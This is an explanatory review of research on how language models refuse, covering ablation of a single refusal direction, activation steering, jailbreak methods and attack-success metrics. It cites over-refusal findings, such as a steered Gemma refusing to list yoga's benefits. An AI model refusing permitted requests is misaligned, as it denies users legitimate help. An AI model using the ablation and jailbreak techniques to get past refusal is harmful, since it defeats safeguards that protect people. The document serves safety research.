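# Is learned refusal a single switch or layered, graded resistance?

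## How a language model refuses, and how refusal is measured

Refusal is when a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude declines a request, usually with a short apology and a reason. Developers train models to refuse mainly when a request could lead to harm, such as one for help building a weapon. Users and researchers have found many ways around refusal, and their successes and failures are also evidence about how it works inside the model. Refusal might depend on one control that is either on or off, one quantity that makes refusal more or less likely by degrees, or several barriers that an attacker must defeat separately. Most of the internal evidence comes from open-weight models of 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), because their parameters are published and anyone can run, inspect and alter them.

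### From base model to chat model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Pretraining doesn't specifically reward the model for answering a question or for declining to answer.

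Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses. Some of the prompts are harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. For a harmful request, the better response is the refusal, so the model also learns from an example of what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs directly, while the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score responses. Many recent recipes add a last stage of reinforcement learning that, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, scores responses with a fixed rule instead of a separate model.

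The Olmo 3 family of models has a fully public training recipe. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the recipe has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One of its safety datasets supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on a set of harmful requests after each training stage, using another model to judge the answers. The share judged unsafe fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, so nearly all of this model's improvement came from imitating written refusals. DPO then raised the share, and reinforcement learning brought it back down only to 3.9%.

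Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models by different methods in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, and preference training blocked more harmful requests than supervised fine-tuning did. Harmful requests, many of them disguised, succeeded 65.5% of the time against the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, and 1.2% after a preference method called ORPO. Some of the gap between the two methods may come from the data, since the supervised run used 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, while the preference run used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

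Released chat models differ just as widely in how often they refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complies with about 70% of clearly harmful queries, so a finding about refusal in one model may barely apply to another that refuses much less often.

The target of this training has usually been binary. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. They consider this approach brittle when the intent is unclear, and poorly suited to biology or cybersecurity questions that a model can answer safely in general terms but not in detail. The mechanism that training produces need not be binary, though, because a quantity that varies smoothly inside the model can still produce behaviour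 that looks like yes or no.

### Refusal before refusal training

Base models also refuse some harmful instructions. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions each in a chat-like layout and counted the completions that opened with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests.

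Part of this may be contamination. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain ChatGPT's refusals, and their developers may have filtered that text or mixed in synthetic instructions. But the web text used to train LLaMA 1 dates from before ChatGPT's release, and that model also refused about half of the requests, in short, blunt statements unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. A further test, reported in the discussion under the post, found that Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a known collection of text, refused only 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt opened with a line describing a helpful assistant, it refused 100%, although many of those refusals were phrased as an inability to help. Base models' refusal rates evidently depend heavily on how the prompt frames the speaker, so the exact figure of 48% should not carry much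 weight.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a lower initial refusal rate in Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refused 21% of the time, compared with 99% after supervised fine-tuning and 98% for Meta's released chat model. Developers can also begin safety training earlier, during pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), including regular reflections on safety in pretraining cut the rate of successful attacks on one test from 9.89% to 2.92% or 1.01%, depending on the variant, before any fine-tuning.

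### The residual stream and directions

The model turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers (32 in that model), each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and every token has its own. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and small units called neurons, which process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Whatever makes "I'm sorry" the likely opening must therefore be in the residual stream by then.

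Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that the further a vector extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A common way to find a direction is to average the vectors for each of two kinds of prompt and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, with harmful prompts averaging (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction as a vector of length 1, r = (0.6, 0.8).

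Now take one harmful prompt whose vector is h = (5, 5). Its component along r is the dot product, 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Directional ablation subtracts that component:

h′ = h − (h · r) r = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along r. A harmless prompt at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and ablation also takes it to (0.8, −0.6), so later layers would receive the same vector for both prompts. In a real model, ablation leaves thousands of other dimensions intact, and the model can still write fluently about the topic. Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction instead of removing a component. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to the harmless prompt gives (5, 5), the harmful prompt's vector.

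Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both operations to 13 open chat models and found in each a direction that controls refusal. Kissane and colleagues used the same tools to test whether post-training creates the refusal mechanism or inherits it. They took the direction from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B and ablated it in the base versions, which then almost stopped refusing. Ablation did not work in base LLaMA 1 7B.

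Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from base model to chat model. In the Llama-3.1-8B chat model, ablating its own refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction instead left them at 95%. They report the same limited transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, because a base model can respond to the chat model's direction even if its own direction gives little control over the chat model.

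Pretraining does seem to teach a model to recognize harm. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, took neurons tied to refusal in Qwen3 chat models and examined them in the base versions, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the base models, these neurons already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They responded at the harmful words themselves in three of the four base models, but in the chat models they responded at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

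### Attacks on refusal

An attack is any intervention that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise decline. The most familiar attacks rewrite the prompt by setting the request inside a story, arguing for it, or translating it into a language that is rare in the training data. Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often gibberish, that a search program appends to the request and adjusts to make compliance more likely. Many-shot prompting fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, so that the model continues the pattern. Repeated attempts send the same request again and rely on chance, since chat models normally pick each token at random according to the predicted probabilities. Fine-tuning attacks train the model further, and a small amount of training can be enough to remove refusal. Activation edits, such as ablation and steering, change the residual stream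 while the model runs.

Activation edits require access to the model's parameters, and fine-tuning requires access to either the parameters or a developer's fine-tuning service. Rewritten prompts, many-shot prompts and repeated attempts require only a chat window.

### Scoring a response

Researchers have to score a model's responses to tell whether an attack worked, and there are usually too many to read. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Phrase matching takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but it measures only the wording. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model may apologize and then supply the harmful content, or may change the subject without using any stock phrase.

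A second method passes the response to a classifier, a smaller model trained to detect harmful content. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes the weakness of general-purpose toxicity classifiers here: a response can be offensive without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can be perfectly polite. Most recent work gives a capable language model written criteria and uses it as a judge. The StrongREJECT criteria, for example, ask whether the response refuses (r is 1 if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing (c, from 1 to 5). The score is

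z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

which is 0 for any refusal and 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer.

The choice among these methods can reverse a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B and scored them with all three methods. Translation into rarely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases by phrase matching, 62.7% by a classifier and 2.7% by a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria. It was the best of the eight attacks on the first two measures and the worst on the third. When the team read the responses selected for Vicuna, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which left out "I'm sorry" but gave nothing useful. The judge was more lenient than the classifier on a science-fiction framing, which succeeded in 37.3% of cases by the judge and none by the classifier.

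That result bears on *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), which counts a response as a success whenever its classifier does not label it a refusal. The paper reports success rates of 97% to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. It discards incoherent responses, but a response that merely translated the request back into English would pass its checks on language and length. The two studies use different models, so comparing them cannot show how far the rates are inflated, but it does show that they are safer to read as rates of non-refusal than as rates of harmful help.

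Judges also make mistakes, and cautious ones tend to undercount successful attacks. The research organisation FAR.AI counts an attack as successful only if three automated judges agree. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked this procedure against 600 responses labelled by people. It matched the human label 89.0% of the time and counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

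### Over-refusal, attack success rate and log-odds

A model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. Refusing safe requests is called over-refusal, and researchers measure it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. The training comparison by Nguyen and colleagues shows why over-refusal should be reported alongside any safety score. Supervised fine-tuning raised over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B from 6.0% to 59.6%, while it was 34.4% after the preference method, which blocked far more attacks. The supervised model became much more likely to refuse, but its ability to tell which requests deserved refusal didn't improve as much. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that ranking leading models by refusal rate alone puts them in the wrong order in biology. Its 141 prompts come in matched sets of three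 that share a task and differ only in level of risk.

Studies usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers under it. They often allow several tries and count a request as answered if any one response passes, so the ASR depends on the number of tries. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, the ASR was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the judge. An ASR is also an average over requests, so a rate of 50% doesn't distinguish a model that always answers half of the requests and never the rest from one that answers every request half of the time.

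Percentages are awkward for comparing attacks of different strength because they bunch up near 0 and 100. Log-odds spread out the values near both ends. If p is the probability of compliance, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability of compliance | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

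On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 10% is a step of 2.40, slightly larger than the step of 2.20 from 10% to 50%, although in percentage points it is less than a quarter of the size. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add on the log-odds scale. An attack that adds 2.20 would take a request from 10% to 50%, but a request that starts at 1% would reach only about 8%.

The same scale can be used to study the model's internals. Kazemi and colleagues add up the probability that the model gives to a list of refusal phrases, convert the total to log-odds, and search for the neurons that change it most. On this scale, 0% and 100% have no finite value, so an experiment in which all 50 requests fail, or all 50 succeed, gives only a bound on how strong the resistance was.

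## Three accounts of refusal and what each predicts

The question of whether refusal is a switch or a set of layers combines three questions. How many quantities inside the model affect the decision? Does refusal give way suddenly or gradually as an attack gets stronger? If several parts are involved, does refusal require all of them, or is any one enough?

The answers can vary separately. A light switch and a dimmer are both single controls, but only the switch is abrupt. A burglar alarm's sensor, cable and siren are three dependent stages, so a burglar can silence the alarm by disabling any one of them. If a house has three complete alarms, they are backups for each other, and the burglar has to disable all three.

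### The three accounts

On the switch account, a single internal quantity determines whether the model refuses. Let u be the pressure of an attack, meaning how far it pushes that quantity towards compliance, and let θ be the request's threshold, which can vary between requests. The model complies when u is greater than θ and refuses when u is smaller, so the probability of compliance is either 0 or 1.

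The AI researcher Lucas Beyer suggested in 2024 that training might produce a single switch because the easiest way for a model to do well on safety data is to detect a topic and "flip into a single, easily-findable 'refusal mode'". Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, describes refusal as a thin gate that post-training adds to a model. In OLMo-3-7B, this gate responded to signs of harm but largely not to the broader moral content that the model uses to judge right and wrong. Ablating it cut refusals from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. These results support a single removable control but don't show that it has a sharp threshold, since a gate can also be partly open.

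Arditi and colleagues call the direction they found both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their main experiments compare removing the direction, leaving it alone, and adding it at full strength. The results are good evidence that one quantity matters, but they leave open what happens between those settings.

The single-scale account also has one internal quantity, but the quantity sets the probability of refusal smoothly. If b is the log-odds of compliance without an attack, and an attack adds u to it, the probability of compliance is

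p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + u))

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed refusal directions for 11 categories of request, including those that are dangerous, lack information or ask for things the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet steering along any of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, at similar rates. They conclude that the directions act as one shared control knob, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model words its refusal. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give the account an exact form in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their model, steering and examples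 in the prompt each add to the log-odds of a behaviour, but they tested it mostly on personas rather than on refusal.

On the layered account, several partly independent barriers each resist an attack, and the model complies only if the attack gets past all of them. If q₁ is the probability of getting past one barrier, q₂ the probability of then getting past another, and so on, the probability of compliance is

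p = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

Any one of these barriers is enough to stop the request, so the others serve as backups. Each could be sharp or smooth. The barriers need not match the transformer's layers one to one, since one barrier could involve many layers and one layer could contribute to several barriers.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) comes close to this account for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It concludes that their refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, and that each can carry part of the signal when the other changes. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that ordinary training doesn't produce layered refusal with working backups, and they propose a training method that does.

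### Two attacks, worked through

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and attacks A and B each raise this to 10%. The accounts predict different results when an attacker uses both in one prompt.

For comparison, an attacker could send one prompt with A and another with B. If the two attempts are independent, both fail 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so at least one succeeds 19% of the time.

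On the single-scale account, the two attacks' shifts in log-odds add, so their effects on the odds multiply. The odds of compliance start at 1 to 99, and either attack alone multiplies them by 11, to 1 to 9. Both together multiply them by 11 × 11 = 121, to 121 to 99, which is a probability of 121/220, or 55%.

For the layered account, suppose the model has two independent barriers and a request gets past each of them 10% of the time. It gets past both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which matches the starting rate. If attack A completely defeats one barrier, compliance rises to 10%. If attack B completely defeats the other, B alone also gives 10%, and the two attacks together give 100%. But if both attacks defeat the same barrier, using them together still gives no more than 10%.

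Dependent stages predict a much lower compliance rate under the combined attacks than separate barriers do. The model refuses only if both stages work, so the probability of refusal is the product of the probabilities that each stage works. Attack A weakens one stage and cuts refusal from 99% to 90%, a factor of 0.909. Attack B does the same to the other stage. Together they cut refusal to 0.99 × 0.909 × 0.909, or 82%, so the model complies 18% of the time. This is almost the same as for separate tries, because in both cases the attacker needs only one of two things to go wrong.

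| How the two attacks combine | Compliance |
|---|---|
| They defeat the same barrier | 10% |
| They weaken different dependent stages | 18% |
| The attacker tries them separately | 19% |
| They add shifts in log-odds | 55% |
| They defeat different barriers | 100% |

The gaps between these figures are wide because the example uses strong attacks. When two attacks act on different independent barriers, the combined rate is the product of their separate rates divided by the starting rate, which here is 10% × 10% / 1% = 100%. If each attack had raised compliance from 1% to only 5%, this rule would give 25% and adding log-odds would give 21.5%. An experiment with 50 requests couldn't reliably distinguish the two. Adding log-odds multiplies the odds, and at low probabilities the odds nearly equal the probability, so the two rules give similar results. The single-scale and layered accounts make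 clearly different predictions only when the combined attack gets the model to comply often.

The example also assumes that the two barriers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general rule for two barriers that face the same input. If the input gets past them at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, it gets past both at the rate

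p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each barrier alone lets through 10% of requests, the two together let through 1% plus 9% times ρ. That is 1% if the barriers are independent, 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10%, the same as a single barrier, if they are perfectly correlated.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much real safeguards differ in what they miss. They ran an attack against Vicuna-7B with each of seven safeguards, including prompt filters and a separate model that checks for harmful content. No pair of safeguards failed on the same requests more consistently than the unprotected model did across two runs of the attack. But most of the safeguards let through nearly everything that the unprotected model did, and much of the correlation between their failures came from some requests being easier than others. The study tested external safeguards, not learned refusal. Barriers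 inside one model share the same prompt and training, so there is no reason to assume that they would be more independent.

### Why a smooth curve does not rule out a switch

In the calculations so far, 1% and 10% are the chances that an attack works on a single request. If refusal is a single switch, a 10% success rate can only mean that the attack always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest.

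Suppose that the thresholds differ from request to request and follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails. If m is the average threshold, the share of requests with a threshold below u is

1 / (1 + e^−(u − m))

This is the single-scale formula with −m in place of b. If m = 4.60, 1% of requests have thresholds below zero, so the model answers them without an attack. An attack with a pressure of 2.40 raises the share answered to 10%, and two such attacks, with a total pressure of 4.80, raise it to 55%. Although every request has a perfectly sharp threshold, the average across requests rises smoothly with pressure and also matches the single-scale prediction for combined attacks.

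The 55% figure also depends on the choice of distribution. If the thresholds followed a normal distribution instead, the same two attacks would reach 41% of requests. A result near 55% would therefore support a logistic curve over a normal one, but it wouldn't show whether the curve describes chances within each request or differences between requests. The same limit applies to Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which they fitted to averages over many prompts.

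Toxicologists face a version of this problem when a dose of poison kills half of a group of animals. Each animal may have had a 50% chance of dying, or half of them may have had a tolerance below that dose. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival under Dynamic Chemical Stress* uses a hypothetical example to show how a second dose could separate the two explanations. A first dose kills 50 of 100 fish, and the survivors recover completely before receiving the same dose again. If death is a matter of chance, the second dose kills 25. If each fish has a fixed tolerance, the second dose kills none, because all the survivors can tolerate it.

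The same test works on refusal. Suppose attack A succeeds on 10 of 100 requests, and a researcher repeats it on the 90 that the model refused. It should succeed on about 9 more if each request has a 10% chance on every attempt, and on none if each has a fixed threshold. If a second attack, B, exerts the same pressure as A on the same internal quantity, the switch account predicts that B succeeds on the same 10 requests. If every request instead has an independent 10% chance under each attack, only about one would succeed under both.

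The test is hard to run cleanly on animals. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, gave beetles the same dose up to three times, about a month apart. Among beetles from unsprayed meadows, far more died after the first dose than after later ones, as fixed tolerances predict. Among beetles from sprayed rapeseed fields, the death rate was about the same after the first two doses, as chance predicts. But earlier spraying may already have killed the most sensitive beetles in those fields, and a formal comparison of the two explanations was inconclusive. Ashauer (2024), in *Correspondence on "Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles"*, adds that either explanation can fit the same data if the animals recover at different speeds. This problem doesn't arise with language models, because a researcher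 can send the same prompt to the same model any number of times without one attempt affecting the next.

To detect a gradual change in refusal, a researcher has to let the model vary its answers. Arditi and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. If the first token alone determined whether the model refused or answered, the model would refuse every time whether the probability of refusal was 51% or 99%. Greedy decoding can therefore make a gradual change look sharp.

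In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, across four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. With greedy decoding, 5% to 12% of requests changed label across five runs, compared with 13% to 24% at the highest temperature. Larsen attributes the changes under greedy decoding to small differences in hardware arithmetic and to errors by the judge.

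A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. The unstable requests were mostly ones where the harm is debatable. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A strict switch cannot produce these label changes, except those caused by hardware or the judge. But requests whose labels never changed don't prove that a switch exists, because a request with a 1% chance of compliance would still be refused 20 times in a row 82% of the time.

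A better test would first use an attack to bring requests close to an even chance of success, then try each request 20 times. The single-scale account predicts about 10 successes for each request, while the switch account predicts 0 or 20.

The truth could also lie between the two, with thresholds that differ between requests and are somewhat soft within each. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the variation comes from each source, using three runs of their attack on 100 harmful requests, with and without the safeguards. Differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in success on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 2.73. So if the attack had an even chance of succeeding on a typical request, it would have a 94% chance on a request one standard deviation easier and a 6% chance on one equally harder. This supports large differences between requests. The remaining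 31% is not purely randomness in the model, because each run also searched for a new attack prompt.

### Why several directions need not be several barriers

Researchers have found several refusal directions in the same model. Extra directions make refusal more robust if they are backups, where any one is enough to produce a refusal, but more fragile if they are dependent stages, which must all work. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of disabling each direction, independently of the others. With two backups, refusal fails only if both fail, which happens 1% of the time. With two dependent stages, refusal fails if either one does, which happens 19% of the time. Ten backups would almost never all fail, but with ten dependent stages refusal would fail 65% of the time.

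To tell the accounts apart, researchers can remove one part and see whether the model still refuses. Coalson and Hong did this in four ordinary chat models. Earlier research had found several refusal features in such models, but ablating just one direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests. Coalson and Hong call this pattern "fail-open" because refusal stops when one part fails. The result counts against independent backups but not against dependent stages, and it leaves open whether the threshold is sharp or smooth.

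Their training method is meant to give the model backup ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controls refusal, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. For comparison, they trained a second version in which each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could still use the earlier ones to refuse. Both versions started from Llama3-8B.

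In each version, five of the ten directions could cut compliance below 80% when added individually to harmless prompts, so this test didn't clearly separate the two versions. Removing all ten directions raised the success rate on harmful requests from 0% to only 1% in the version trained for backups, but from 0% to 97% in the other. A direction that can cause refusal by itself is therefore not necessarily a backup.

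In the comparison version, the success rate climbed steadily as Coalson and Hong removed more directions. If the directions were purely dependent stages, removing the first would have ended refusal. The success rate would have stayed the same until the last was removed if they were full backups. A steady climb fits better with the single-scale account, in which each direction contributes part of one total, although averaging over 200 requests could also smooth out sudden changes in individual requests.

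*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose as more directions were removed at once, and with four removed it exceeded the rate from removing the standard single direction. The paper concludes that the directions capture different aspects of refusal, but the result would also fit several directions contributing to one total.

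Some refusal directions may apply to different kinds of requests. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction taken from safety refusals, their models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in categories such as missing information or abilities the model lacks. Whatever produced those remaining refusals did not prevent the models from complying with dangerous requests, so it was not a backup for safety.

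Finding many ways to create refusal also doesn't establish that a model has backup mechanisms for it. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to choose small sets of a model's components, and editing either set made the model refuse. The sets overlapped by only 3% to 6% in each of the four models tested. The paper infers that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets are enough to produce it. But the sets could all act through one shared mechanism, and disabling that mechanism would then stop them all from producing refusal. To show that the sets are backups, an experiment would have to disable one and find that refusal survives because of another.

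Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, did find parts that seem to take over from one another. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activations into many features, to search for features whose removal made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. On those requests, 77 of the 110 features they found in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, so they tried removing only the active ones. Llama then answered 372 of 861 requests, down from about 600 when they removed the full set, and Gemma answered 103, down from about 280. They explain the drop by proposing that some inactive features become active when others are removed, and then restore refusal.

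This can be consistent with the finding that removing one direction is enough to stop refusal. Prakash and colleagues began their search with the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. If those features come earlier in the model and can substitute for one another, but all act through that direction, then removing a few of them would leave refusal working, but removing the direction would block the effect of them all.

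## Removing one direction: the evidence for a single control

The strongest evidence for a single control comes from Arditi and colleagues. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction that they could remove to stop refusal or add to cause it. The models belong to five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. But with its usual system prompt in place, Llama 2 still refused most harmful requests after they removed the direction, which is harder to explain with a single control.

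### Choosing one vector

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at the chat template tokens between the request and the answer. These are the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. For each layer and token position, they took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts as a candidate vector. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

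The team chose among them using another 32 prompts of each kind. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, so they measured refusal as the log-odds that one of those tokens comes first. They picked the vector whose removal lowered this figure most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to raise the average log-odds of refusing harmless prompts above zero, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The vector also couldn't come from the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the words that begin a refusal.

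The best vector came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, but from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Adding the vector to harmless prompts brought the average log-odds of refusal to 7.68 in Llama-3 8B, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9%, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, or about 53%. The Llama-3 70B vector therefore only just met the selection criterion. Arditi and colleagues present the work as proof that such a direction exists, and say that their method of finding it is probably not the best.

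### Removing and adding the direction

Let r be the chosen vector scaled to length 1. The team ablated r at every token, after both the attention step and the neurons in every layer, so no later part of the model could receive anything along r. In the addition test, they added the vector at its original length at every token, but only in the layer it came from.

They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts, and 100 harmless ones. The unaltered models refused nearly all the harmful requests. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of responses containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated as safe from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ because a response can avoid refusing and still be harmless. For instance, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth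 is round.

Adding the vector had the opposite effect, and Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because it said the information could be dangerous. After ablation, Llama-3 8B would still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for one, so ablation doesn't work just by blocking stock phrases.

Any large disturbance to the activations might reduce refusal, so the experiment needs a comparison with an arbitrary direction. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, made that comparison in an informal replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, while removing a random direction left them at 100%. Adding the refusal direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 16% to 84%, while adding a random vector of the same length resulted in a 9% refusal rate. Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B, but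 it refused only about 40% of harmful prompts before any intervention, below the minimum Leung had set in advance for a meaningful test.

### Effects on other abilities

If ablation damaged a model's general abilities, a fall in refusal would be hard to interpret. Arditi and colleagues checked for such damage with standard tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on school mathematics problems dropped from 48.1% to 41.8%.

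But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for a cover-up. The direction therefore seems to influence how readily a model challenges a user as well as whether it refuses.

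### The system prompt in Llama 2

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to guide the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues also tested their edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark whose rules require each model's default system prompt. They repeated the test without the system prompt, because anyone who has a model's parameters can leave it out.

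| Model with the direction removed | ASR with default system prompt | ASR without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and dangerous content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. But when the team gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the ASR fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. They then tried 12 system prompt settings on each 7B model, including a blank prompt and no prompt. The ASR averaged 30.0% in Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% in Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9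 points. They suggest that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general, but caution that a more systematic study is needed to establish this.

In Llama-2 7B, adding the system prompt eliminated about 70% of the successes that ablation achieved without it. Ablation removes the component along the direction r at every layer, so the system prompt must be affecting the edited model through something else, which is some evidence of a second barrier.

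The same HarmBench results also suggest that some of Llama 2's refusal doesn't depend on r. If all of it did, an optimised suffix shouldn't do much better than removing r completely. But with the system prompt in place, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 36.0% on Llama-2 70B, compared with 22.6% and 4.4% for ablation. On Qwen 7B, the two attacks were about equally successful, at 79.5% for suffixes and 79.2% for ablation.

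Another possible explanation is that Llama 2 has a single control that the method located imperfectly. The team found r using chat templates that contain only the user's request. With a system prompt present, the refusal signal might lie along a slightly different direction, so removing r would leave part of it behind. The HarmBench results also lack a figure for the unaltered Llama 2 without its system prompt, which is needed to check whether the system prompt and the direction combine as independent barriers would.

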